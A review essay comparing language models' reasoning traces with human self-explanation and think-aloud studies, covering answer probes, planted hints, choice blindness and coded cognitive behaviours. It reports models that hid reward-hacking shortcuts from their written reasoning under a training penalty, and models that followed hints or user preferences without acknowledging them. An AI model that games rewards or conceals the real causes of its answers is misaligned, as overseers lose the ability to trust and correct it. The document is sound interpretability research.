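The probe may also be detecting the option the trace is about to name, rather than the final answer. When a trace weighs several options, the network's activity just before it names each one must contain that name. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested for this with puzzles that had several named candidates. They took the activity just before a trace mentioned a wrong candidate, and trained one probe to predict that mention and another to predict the final answer. For Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was right 96.6% of the time,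 compared with about 23% for guessing, and the second was right 22.1% of the time, compared with about 19%. The activity could therefore be used to predict the next name but almost nothing about the final answer.

Han and colleagues found the reverse with Qwen3-8B on MMLU. The final answer was much easier to read than the next option, even before the trace had mentioned any option. When the model was going to answer wrongly, the probe's prediction matched the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct answer 12%, so it reflected the model's choice rather than which answer was correct. This supports Boppana and colleagues' reading of their MMLU results. Han and colleagues changed the model, the task and the probe together, so they can't tell which change reversed the result. Perhaps there was no early answer to find on the puzzles, since another model they tested, Llama-3.1-8B, did no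 better than chance on them without written reasoning.

A model may not have settled on an answer even when a probe can read a partial result in its activity. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used probes to read carried digits in a model's activity and separately tracked which answer the model preferred. The model usually settled on the correct answer only near the end of the trace.

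### Predicting people's choices

Neuroscientists have run into the same problem with people. In *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (2008), Soon, Brass and colleagues scanned people who chose when to press a button and which hand to use, then reported when they had become aware of deciding. A classifier trained on the scans, much like a probe, detected information about the choice up to ten seconds before that moment. In *Predicting free choices for abstract intentions* (2013), people chose whether to add or subtract, and researchers could predict the choice four seconds ahead.

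The predictions were far less accurate than those for language models. Soon's dissertation, *The Unconscious Formation of Motor and Abstract Intentions*, puts them at about 60% across three studies, where guessing would give 50%. A slight leaning toward one hand could produce that result even if no decision had been made. A critique, *Free will debates*, likewise argues that brain activity before awareness can be interpreted in more than one way.

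These studies also provide little evidence about inner speech. The participants had no reason to choose left over right, so they had nothing to work out in words, and the researchers recorded when people became aware of a choice but not what they said to themselves. In a closer comparison, people would reason silently through easy and hard questions while researchers tried to predict their answers.

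### Easy questions and hard ones

The form of a question affects how early its answer appears. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made Qwen3 models and GPT-OSS 20B answer before their traces began and again after every sentence. The answer never changed on 50–68% of multiple-choice questions and 87–99% of choices between tools, but on only 8–31% of mathematics problems with numerical answers. With only a rough idea of the answer, a model can pick one of four options but is much less likely to produce the right number. Studies of multiple-choice questions and tool use, which include most of those above, therefore probably exaggerate how often models settle on an answer early.

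Both of Boppana and colleagues' question sets were multiple choice, so difficulty seems to matter too. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, disagree about how much it matters. They looked for the sentence after which a forced answer suddenly became confident, and found that its position depended more on the model than on the task. It came 13–23% of the way through Gemma 4's traces and 43–68% of the way through GPT-OSS 20B's. But they excluded the easiest problems, which a model could already answer correctly without a trace, and this would hide much of the effect of difficulty.

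On the problems that remained, the early part of the trace mattered a lot. Some traces passed through one or more confident wrong guesses before reaching the final answer. When Scalena and colleagues changed a fifth of the numbers in the part of GPT-OSS's traces leading up to the decisive sentence, 61% of the answers on competition mathematics stayed the same, compared with 95% when they changed a fifth of the numbers after it. Changing half of the later numbers still altered 28% of the answers, so the model was using the later reasoning to some extent, although Scalena and colleagues call it "epiphenomenal".

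The accompanying role therefore seems common on easy questions, where the model has often reached an answer before writing the first word and the trace rarely changes it. It is less common on hard questions, where the words usually carry or support the reasoning at first and may merely accompany it once the answer stops changing.

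## Causes that people and models leave out of their explanations

When Esakkiraja and colleagues pushed Qwen3 toward using a tool, the model wrote reasons for using it but didn't mention the push. Psychologists have studied similar omissions in people since at least 1931. In the usual experiment, researchers introduce an influence, show that it changes people's answers, and check whether people mention it when they explain their answers.

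Suppose 30 of 100 people choose option C on a quiz, and 60 of another 100 choose it after seeing a note that an expert prefers C. The note changed about 30 answers, but researchers can't tell whose, because about half of the 60 would have chosen C anyway. Those people leave nothing out of their explanations if they don't mention the note. With a language model, researchers can ask the same question with and without the note and see which answers changed, but some may have changed by chance, since a model's answers can vary from run to run.

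### Stockings and detergents

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed experiments of this kind and added several new ones. In the best known, 52 passersby looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings, said which was the best quality, and explained their choice. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson found the effect by accident, while trying without success to influence people with the smell of the garments.

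In another experiment, 81 students memorized pairs of words and later named the first example of a category that came to mind. Those who had memorized "ocean" with "moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such pairs, memorizing the words doubled the share of students who gave the expected answer, from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it. Some of these explanations may have been correct, because about half of the students who gave the expected answer would probably have given it without the word pair.

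People also named influences that had no effect. Some students watched a film while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise didn't measurably change their ratings of the film, but 55% of them said it had lowered at least one.

Norman Maier's 1931 experiment found both kinds of mistake. People had to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to hold at once. When they got stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging, and within 45 seconds they typically thought of making a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questions. Some people had first seen him twirl a weight on a cord, which didn't help anyone solve the problem. They all credited the twirling and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

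### Whether an observer could have guessed

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain themselves by judging which causes are plausible, much as they would explain someone else's behavior. Someone who likes a stocking would therefore cite its look and leave out its place on the table, which isn't a plausible reason for liking it. On this account, people are right whenever the real cause happens to be plausible, and an observer would be right just as often.

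Nisbett and a colleague tested this with a long file about a woman applying for a job as a crisis counselor. They varied five details, such as whether she was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants judged the woman and then rated how much each detail had influenced them. Observers, who never saw the file, guessed how much each detail would influence their own judgment. The table gives the correlations.

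| Judgment of the applicant | Participants' reports and observers' guesses | Participants' reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Sympathy toward clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| How much they liked her | 0.89 | −0.31 |

Participants described the influences on their judgments of intelligence very accurately, but observers did equally well (0.98). Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct explanation shows self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who has just a general description of the situation.

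Critics soon objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report, and that several of the studies used the wrong statistical tests. The critics reanalyzed the job-applicant study and found clear evidence that participants had some access to the causes of their judgments. The correlations are also less reliable than they look, because each compares averages for only five details.

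*Telling More Than We Can Know* itself lists other weaknesses. The planted influence may have been only one of several causes, and the participants may have been right that something else mattered more. People asked about the position of stockings may have denied its effect to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that skeptical readings of the stocking study rest on a mistake about what introspection is supposed to reveal. This argument has some merit, because a shopper could accurately report that the last pair seemed softest without knowing that its position had made it seem so.

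### A man with a divided brain

In the 1970s, the neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux studied a man known as P.S., whose surgeons had cut the main bundle of fibers between the two halves of his brain to treat epilepsy. They showed a chicken claw to the left half, which controls speech in most people, and a snowy scene to the right half. They asked him to pick related pictures, and he pointed to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. When they asked why, he said the claw went with the chicken, and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

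The half of his brain that produced the explanation had no information about the snow. Gazzaniga argued that the left half contains an "interpreter" that makes sense of whatever the person does. The case is closer to the steering of Qwen3 than to the stocking study, because the shoppers could see how the stockings were arranged. It shows that a person can give a fluent and apparently sincere explanation while lacking the relevant fact. But the operation is rare, and the case can't show how often people with intact brains explain themselves this way.

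### Explaining a choice they didn't make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces. On some trials they secretly presented the rejected face as the chosen one and asked people why they had chosen it. People often failed to notice and explained a choice they hadn't made, which Johansson and colleagues call choice blindness. The explanations can't have been accurate memories of why people chose that face, although some of the reasons may have applied to both faces. According to the British Psychological Society, people's explanations were as emotional, detailed and confident for the swapped faces as for the faces they had really chosen.

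How often people notice a swap depends on what the experimenters swap. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 people detected 34.4% of swaps between neutral faces, in line with earlier results, but only 17.8% of swaps between sad ones. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) swapped jams and teas after people had tasted or smelled them, and people detected no more than a third of the swaps. Even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, people detected no more than half.

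Reported detection also depends on when researchers ask. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, about 10% of a group of adolescents objected to a swap at the time, but more than half said afterwards that they had noticed one. Some may have said so only because the question suggested it, while others may have noticed and kept quiet. Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the original experiment had ruled out reluctance to speak up as the explanation. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* disputes this, using changes in pupil size and behavior as evidence that many people who don't report a swap have detected it.

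If that is right, choice blindness is partly a failure to report a swap that people noticed. Someone who notices the wrong photograph and politely praises its smile has invented a reason, but hasn't misunderstood their own mind. The comparison with P.S. would also be weaker, because he couldn't have mentioned the snow however frank he was.

In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) present choice blindness as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work. They note that the 1977 article is among the most cited on consciousness, but that no experimental research program had followed it up.

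### Reports during a task and after it

In the most influential reply to Nisbett and Wilson, Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that a report's accuracy depends on when and how someone asks for it. People who think aloud while working only have to voice what is already in their short-term memory. People who are asked later have to retrieve it, and a "why" question invites them to work out a likely cause instead of remembering one.

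Nisbett and Wilson had partly anticipated this. They accepted that people might do better if an experimenter coached them to watch their own thoughts and then interrupted them in the middle of a decision. Their claim was about questions asked seconds or minutes after the decision.

Asking people earlier wouldn't reveal every cause, though, because a cause that never reaches short-term memory will be missing from a report at any time. A shopper who thinks aloud can say "this one feels smoother" as she reaches the last pair, and that report may be accurate, but she will mention the pair's position only if she thinks about it.

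### Hints planted in a prompt

Miles Turpin and colleagues applied the design to language models in 2023. In one version, they arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always (A), which made models more likely to choose (A) on a new question. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) summarizes the result as showing that models could use chain-of-thought to rationalize answers that came from such superficial cues. The models' reasons for choosing (A) were about the subject of the question, just as the shoppers' reasons were about the stockings.

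Those models were not reasoning models. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a later comparison in which three early reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than non-reasoning models. The comparison used only one set of questions and one kind of hint, in which the prompt suggests what the user believes.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 open-weight reasoning models. It checked both the reasoning trace and the final answer that a user would see.

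| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of influenced cases |
|---|---|
| In the trace only | 55.4% |
| In both the trace and the answer | 32.3% |
| In the answer only | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would have learned of the hint in about a third of the cases, compared with 88% for someone who also read the traces. When the trace mentions the hint and the answer doesn't, the model can't have left it out for lack of information, because the trace is part of its input as it writes the answer. The model is then more like the people who may have noticed a swapped photograph and kept quiet than like P.S.

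### Cues from users and cues from tools

A model can acknowledge a hint without saying that it affected the answer. For example, it can write "the user seems to be conservative" and then argue for a conservative policy as though it had weighed only the merits. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) therefore checked whether the model stated that it had decided to tailor its answer.

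In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the model also receives a cue about the user's politics. The cue is either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model has to infer the preference. It appears with identical wording in either the user's message or a tool result. The other scenarios concern preferences such as whether the user thinks like an expert or a novice.

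Gema and colleagues calculated how often a model followed the preference without stating a decision to do so:

unstated following = F × (1 − D)

F is the share of answers that follow the preference, and D is the share of those answers whose trace states the decision. If a model follows half of the cues and states the decision 80% of the time, its rate of unstated following is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. If it states the decision 20% of the time, the rate is 40%.

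All 15 models in the study stated the decision less often when the cue came from a tool than when it came from the user. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All 15 also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference. The result for tools matters for AI agents, which get much of their information by searching files, reading email and calling other programs.

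Instructions helped only a little. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the difference between users and tools by at most seven points. Asking them to credit their sources reduced the difference in seven models. In the Qwen 3.5 models, the difference shrank mostly because they followed more of the users' preferences without saying so, not because they became more open about information from tools.

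Some of the difference may come from coincidence rather than concealed influence. Gema and colleagues left out questions on which a model took a firm position without a cue, but an answer could still match a preference by chance. Each preference had two opposing sides, and on average answers followed the cue only 43–58% of the time, depending on the condition. If models gave less weight to tool results, more of the matches would be coincidences, with no decision to state. A second language model acting as judge found the same pattern but counted more stated decisions for every model, so the exact rates also depend on who reads the traces.

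### Omissions that nobody planted

A planted hint may draw out behavior that is rare in ordinary use. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) looked for misleading traces on naturally worded questions. They asked models, in separate conversations, whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Models sometimes answered "yes" to both and wrote a reasonable-looking argument each time. Something about the form of the question must have influenced at least one answer, but the argument didn't mention it. Arcuschin and colleagues stress that such cases are real but rare, and that most traces are faithful and informative.

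Contradictory answers reveal a bias only if it appears when someone reverses the question. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a more general method, which changes parts of a prompt and checks whether the model's choice changes too. The method found many more cases in a reasoning model. In one, the model wrote in its trace that it chose the cartoon *Phineas and Ferb* because the show is famous, but the tests contradicted this explanation. In others, the model asserted nothing false, but its trace left out so much of the decision that nobody could have predicted the choice from it. Tools for examining a model's internal activity didn't help explain its behavior any better than the transcript alone.

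### A penalty on written reasoning

Training can also make a model leave causes out. Google reported in October 2026 that a penalty for reward hacking had accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning as well as to its solutions (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). In reward hacking, a model finds a shortcut that earns reward without doing the task as its developers intended. Because the penalty applied to both, the model could lower it either by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less.

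Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that during training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, from 100 to 126 for example, the number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. On those figures, the penalty mainly added unmentioned shortcuts and did little to reduce mentioned ones.

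In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the omissions, though Google's example is one small training run that wasn't part of any released model. Google cites it as a reason not to penalize what models write in their reasoning.

### What a missing cause means

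A shopper explains her choice after making it, so her explanation can't have affected it. If she leaves out the position of the stockings, her explanation is incomplete. A model writes its reasoning trace before its answer, so the trace can affect the answer. When a trace leaves out a hint, the model may have taken the answer straight from the hint without using the written steps. Or the hint may have influenced which steps the model wrote, and those steps may then have produced the answer.

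*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) compared reasoning traces for 100 questions with and without a cue that suggested an answer. The model switched to the suggested answer on 58 questions, had already given it on 37, and did not adopt it on five. With the cue present, far fewer of the written steps affected the answer. On the five questions where the model did not adopt the suggestion, about as many steps affected the answer as without the cue, although five questions are too few to be sure. A cue therefore seems able to stop some written steps from affecting the answer, so that they merely accompany it.

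A model's explanation of an answer it has already given is the closest counterpart to the shopper's explanation. When Claude was asked how it had added 36 and 59, it said that it carried the one, but its network had used two parallel pathways instead. Carrying the one is the usual explanation for such a sum, and it appeared many times in Claude's training text. As in Nisbett and Wilson's work, an observer who knew nothing about Claude's network would have guessed the same.

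The studies of stockings and swapped faces recorded only what people said after they chose. To match the model experiments, psychologists would need to know what the shopper said to herself as she chose, and they could ask her to think aloud. If her inner speech was all about knit and softness, it left out a cause, as a model's reasoning trace can, but it might still have determined which pair she picked.

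### Tests of introspection

*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* proposes that a model's report about itself counts as introspective if it is accurate and the internal state it describes helped cause it. When Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a poem about elephants and described its creative process, the description included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model had no means of doing. The most likely source of that description is the many accounts human writers have given of their own work.

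Another Gemini model did better when asked about its temperature, a setting that controls how random its choice of words is. At a low temperature, it observed that its recent answers had been consistent and unadventurous, and correctly concluded that the setting was low. At a high temperature, it produced garbled text and no accurate answer. The correct report meets the proposed definition because the setting affected the text from which the model drew its conclusion. But anyone reading that text could have reached the same conclusion, so the report fails Nisbett and Wilson's stricter test.

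Experiments that inject a "thought" can pass that test. In 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic altered a model's internal activity to represent a particular concept, much as researchers steer a model toward "yes", and asked whether it noticed anything. According to Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026), models could at least sometimes detect and describe the injection, and other researchers have since begun to map how far this ability extends. The injected concept appears nowhere in the prompt, so if a model names it before its own text has hinted at it, neither an observer with only the transcript nor a model repeating how people talk about their minds could have guessed it.

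This makes it harder to argue that everything a model writes about itself is imitation. But a model that can detect an injected concept may still be unable to report the two pathways it uses for addition, or the effect of a hint. An injected concept is a large and unusual disturbance, whereas the pathways and the hint's effect are part of how the network normally works.

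## Checking, backtracking and subgoals in transcripts of thinking

Psychologists study thinking as it happens by having people think aloud while they solve a problem, instead of asking them to explain their thinking afterwards. Researchers can divide the recording into steps, as they can with a language model's reasoning trace, and mark where the solver sets a subgoal, checks a result or gives up on an approach.

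### Coding what a solver says

Psychologists call this method protocol analysis, where a protocol is the transcript of what someone said. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed it to work out which mental steps a person takes. One of their best-known problems is DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a different digit. At the start, the solver knows only that D is 5. The words below are invented, but the reasoning is correct.

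| What the solver says | Code | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "5 and 5 is 10, so T is 0 and I carry 1." | Inference | T = 0 |
| "R is in three columns, so I'll find R next." | Subgoal | |
| "Two Ls and the 1 make R, so R is odd. It's also 5 plus G, so it's 7 or 9." | Inference | R = 7 or 9 |
| "O plus E gives O, so E is 0." | Inference | E = 0 |
| "But T is already 0." | Check | Contradiction |
| "Go back. That column must have a 1 carried into it, so E is 9." | Retreat | E = 9 |
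| "Then R can't be 9, so it's 7." | Inference | R = 7 |

The full solution is 526,485 + 197,485 = 723,970. Someone who saw only the answer couldn't tell that the solver had tried E = 0 and given it up.

Besides labeling steps, Newell and Simon wrote a computer program meant to take the same steps as the person, and compared the two. Coding a protocol by hand takes a long time because it can run to hundreds of remarks. Waterman and Newell (1971), in *Protocol Analysis as a Task for Artificial Intelligence*, tried to automate the coding with a program that tracked what a solver knew at each point. According to Ohlsson (2012), in *The Problems with Problem Solving*, psychologists largely abandoned Newell and Simon's way of inferring strategies from protocols after problem solving lost its central place in the field in the early 1990s. Language models can now do the coding, which has made very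 large studies possible.

### Whether thinking aloud changes the thinking

If speaking changes how people solve a problem, a transcript of them thinking aloud is a poor guide to their silent thought. Ericsson and Simon predicted that people who only voice their thoughts would perform as they do in silence, while people who have to describe or explain their thoughts would perform differently.

In 2011 Mark Fox, Anders Ericsson and Ryan Best tested this by combining 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who spoke during a task with people who did it silently. The average correlation between thinking aloud and performance was −0.03, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. People who had to describe or explain what they were doing performed better than those who worked silently. Both thinking aloud and explaining tended to slow people down.

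An average effect near zero can hide effects on particular tasks. Some experimenters have found that speaking makes people worse at recognizing faces and at solving insight problems, where the solution comes suddenly. Verbal overshadowing is a related effect. But there is good evidence that thinking aloud does little harm on puzzles like DONALD + GERALD.

Unchanged performance when people think aloud doesn't show what the words do, because people who keep quiet, including children, may use inner speech instead. It also doesn't show that the transcript is complete. People can leave out thoughts, especially well-practiced steps that go by too fast to mention, and they can report thoughts they didn't have.

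### Students who don't stop to check

In *Learning to think mathematically* (1992), Schoenfeld used transcripts to study how people manage their work on a problem. He divided each attempt into reading, analyzing, exploring, planning, implementing and verifying, and plotted these activities against time.

One of the problems, from the slides *Learning to Think Mathematically*, asked students to find the largest triangle that fits inside a circle and justify their answer. One pair correctly guessed that the triangle has three equal sides and began to calculate its area. Twenty minutes later they were still calculating, and when Schoenfeld asked how knowing the area would help them, they couldn't say.

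Schoenfeld had more than a hundred videotapes of high school and college students working on unfamiliar problems. In roughly 60% of the attempts, the students quickly chose an approach and never reconsidered it. A mathematician working on a difficult two-part problem spent more than half his time trying to understand it before choosing an approach. He often commented on his progress, such as by saying that he didn't know where to start, and he dropped ideas that weren't leading anywhere. He solved the problem, unlike most of the students, even though he had fewer of the necessary facts at hand than most of them did.

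Schoenfeld then taught students to monitor themselves. While they worked in small groups, he asked what exactly they were doing, why they were doing it and how it would help. At first they had no answers. By the end of the term they were discussing the questions before he asked. After the course, fewer than 20% of attempts followed the old pattern, and more attempts succeeded. One pair made a false start, spent eight and a half minutes on complicated calculations, decided they were getting nowhere, and soon found a solution.

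This is better evidence than the comparison with the mathematician, who differed from the students in many ways besides how he monitored his work. But the course also taught other things about problem solving, and Schoenfeld doesn't describe a comparison group. The students worked in pairs, so some of their remarks were meant for a partner, and a student might say "this isn't working" only because someone is there to hear it.

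### Four behaviors in model traces

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, looked for similar behavior in language models. They used Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to look for four behaviors. The examples here are invented.

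| Behavior | What the coder looks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Comparing a result with what the solution requires | "8 × 4 is 32, which is the target." |
| Backtracking | Dropping an approach after finding a problem with it | "30 + 25 is far too big. I'll subtract instead." |
| Subgoal setting | Proposing an intermediate step to aim for | "First I'll try to make a small number from 30 and 25." |
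| Backward chaining | Working from the target back to the given numbers | "32 is 8 × 4, so I need an 8." |

Gandhi and colleagues chose these behaviors partly because they are easy to identify. The behaviors also let a model search among possible solutions, whereas a model that only moves forward from its first idea has to be right the first time.

### Why one model improved and another didn't

Gandhi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two models, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown. Both have about three billion parameters and started with similarly low scores. After 250 training steps, Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%. Qwen's improvement began around step 30, when its answers became much longer.

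Before any of this training, Qwen showed all four behaviors much more often than Llama did. Reinforcement learning makes a behavior more common only if it turns up in successful attempts. Training could reward backtracking in Qwen, which sometimes found the answer that way, but Llama hardly ever backtracked. Greater size didn't fully make up for this, since even a Llama model with 70 billion parameters seldom backtracked.

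The two models also differ in other ways, including their training text. To test whether the behaviors themselves mattered, Gandhi and colleagues first trained Llama on a small set of worked Countdown problems that contained these behaviors, a step they call priming. They then repeated the reinforcement learning.

| Examples used for priming | Llama's result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
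| None | About 30% |
| All four behaviors, correct answers | Matched or exceeded Qwen |
| All four behaviors, wrong answers only | About the same as with correct answers |
| Empty reasoning, or placeholders as long as the real examples | About 30–35% |

The result with placeholders shows that Llama didn't improve just because it had learned to write more. The result with wrong answers is more surprising. A model can apparently learn how to search from examples that reach a wrong answer, since they still show it how to test a result and start again, and the later training rewards it only when it reaches the right answer.

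When the examples showed all four behaviors, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification but made subgoals and backward chaining rarer. Planning may have been less useful because combinations in Countdown are easy to try and check. When the examples paired backtracking with only subgoals or only backward chaining, that behavior survived. Every set of examples that showed any of the behaviors included backtracking, so the experiment didn't test whether verification, for example, would have been enough without it.

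Gandhi and colleagues also tried a method that didn't depend on Countdown examples. The behaviors were rare even in mathematical web pages, so they selected pages that contained them. They had a language model rewrite these pages as questions with reasoning and answers, then trained Llama on the result. After reinforcement learning, Llama did about as well as Qwen. A version trained on the same amount of mathematical text with few of the behaviors improved little.

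These experiments give good evidence that examples of checking and backtracking can change what a small model is later able to learn. They used only small models and one game, and the effect may differ in current models, which have learned from far more written reasoning.

### People and models under one scheme

Kargupta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, used the same 28-element scheme to code transcripts from people and models. The scheme includes the four behaviors in some form. GPT-4.1 marked the passages that showed each element and scored the element as absent (0), partly present (1) or clearly present (2).

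The first version of the study had 54 recordings of people. A revised version has 1,346 recordings from 236 people, and 192,212 model traces. Most of these traces come from problems that the people didn't attempt, so the fairest comparison uses 30 problems written for the study. Kargupta and colleagues collected all 1,346 recordings on these problems, along with 450 traces from 15 models. Ten of the problems were story problems in mathematics, ten asked for a diagnosis and a remedy, and ten were open-ended cases without a single right answer.

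Model traces were longer, with a median of 475 words against 326, and a longer text has room for more elements. Kargupta and colleagues therefore adjusted each score for the number of words, w:

adjusted score = score × log 368 / log w

This adjustment is small at typical lengths. It multiplies the score of a 475-word trace by 0.96 and the score of a 326-word trace by 1.02. The table gives the average adjusted scores for the elements closest to Gandhi and colleagues' four behaviors.

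| Element | People, correct | People, incorrect | Models, correct | Models, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Backtracking | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| Goal management, including subgoals | 0.97 | 0.69 | 1.26 | 1.00 |
| Backward chaining | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.26 |

Models scored higher than people on 25 of the 28 elements. This is partly because correct attempts contained more of most elements in both groups, and the models were correct more often. People solved about 38% of the problems, while the averages imply that the models solved about 80%. But the models also scored higher on these four elements when only correct attempts were counted. Kargupta and colleagues point out that people leave practiced steps unsaid, so the recordings probably understate how much people check.

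People scored higher on self-awareness, which covers remarks about what one knows or can do, but only by 7.5%. This difference seems to come from failed attempts, in which people said, for example, that they were bad at this type of problem. Among correct attempts, the models scored slightly higher (0.87 against 0.82). People also paid more attention to their own circumstances. One problem described a friend who takes a day or two to answer texts. A participant talked about why slow replies hurt, while a model analyzed "the situation the user described". This may have more to do with who each took the question to be about than with how they reason, since the word "you" invited people to imagine themselves in the situation, while a chatbot learns in training that "you" usually means a user with a problem.

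More importantly, people's logical coherence scores were 0.79 lower in incorrect attempts than in correct ones, while the models' scores were only about 0.18 lower. A person's transcript often sounds confused when their reasoning goes wrong, but a model's trace usually reads smoothly even when the answer is wrong, so readers have less warning. The models checked much less in incorrect attempts, so a lack of checking may be a better sign of a wrong answer than how the text reads.

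Models and people also responded differently to open-ended problems. The models' verification score was 0.76 lower on cases than on story problems, while people's was only 0.16 lower. The models also managed their goals less on cases, while people did so slightly more. Kargupta and colleagues suggest that models learned to check during training on problems with checkable answers, and so check less when there is nothing to recompute. This is plausible, but people's verification score also had less room to fall because it started lower. A lower starting score is a weaker explanation for their steadier goal management.

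In the revised comparison, which uses the larger sample, models score higher than people on hierarchical organization, at 0.90 against 0.34. This also changes part of the original conclusion, which was that people organize their reasoning in nested levels while models mostly move straight ahead. Models still tend to start solving before they have worked out what matters in the problem, as Schoenfeld's students did. On diagnosis problems in the larger collection, 45% of traces began by reasoning forward from the given facts, whereas the pattern most associated with success began by picking out the relevant details.

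### Guiding models with successful patterns

Kargupta and colleagues then used these patterns to guide the models. For each type of problem, they built a sequence of up to seven elements. They started with the element most associated with success among those that opened correct traces, then repeatedly added the next element with the strongest link to success. Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned each sequence into written instructions, which the researchers placed before the problem. They tested 15 models on 11 types of problem, giving each model 50 problems per type, half of which it had previously solved.

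| Models, grouped by accuracy without guidance | Average change | Change on open-ended problems |
|---|---|---|
| Highest five | +5.3 points | +9.7 points |
| Middle five | +1.0 | +2.7 |
| Lowest five | −3.6 | +0.8 |

The best models improved most on dilemmas, by 18.8 points. Kargupta and colleagues conclude that capable models have useful ways of reasoning that they don't use unless prompted. The weakest models may have had trouble following a plan and solving the problem at the same time.

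The gains on open-ended problems may come partly from the grading. These problems have no official answer, so GPT-4.1 compared each response with one written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also wrote the instructions. Guidance could have raised scores by making responses more like Claude's. The researchers compared guidance only with no guidance, so they can't say how much general advice of the same length would have helped. The first version of the study reported improvements of up to 60% on complex problems, but the average gain across all models in the revised version is only 0.9 points.

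### When "let me check" is only a phrase

A coder can identify a sentence that looks like a check but can't tell whether the model would have answered differently without it. Reasoning models learn from text in which checking is common, and training may reward a phrase such as "wait, let me check" because it often comes before a real correction. The phrase could then become a habit that appears even when nothing is in doubt. *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) uses patterns in reasoning to tell models apart, and includes Gandhi and colleagues' four behaviors as a basis for comparison. To the extent that such patterns identify a model, a count of checks partly measures the model's style.

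Counts also depend on the definitions, so two studies could report different numbers for the same traces. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) has a language model read a whole trace and count the checks, changes of approach and subgoals. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) has a language model assign each step to exactly one category. Under its rules, finding an error and turning to another approach is backtracking, not verification, and repeating an earlier result is neither. The sentence "32 is 8 × 4, so I need an 8" would probably count there only as backward chaining. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) treats backward chaining as a way of breaking up a goal, which is close to setting a subgoal.

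Even a reliable count of backtracking is hard to interpret, because solvers have more reason to backtrack on difficult problems. In Kargupta and colleagues' larger collection, backtracking was associated with failure on routine calculations, but on the 30 shared problems the models backtracked more when they were right. Counts of children's private speech are hard to interpret for the same reason.

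A model can also check its work without writing that it is checking. Early in its training on Countdown, Qwen would write that 8 × 35 is 280, "which is too high". Later it often tried one combination after another, without comment, until it reached the target. It must still have been distinguishing failures from successes, since it stopped at the right combination. A coder who looked for statements of verification would have concluded that it was checking less.

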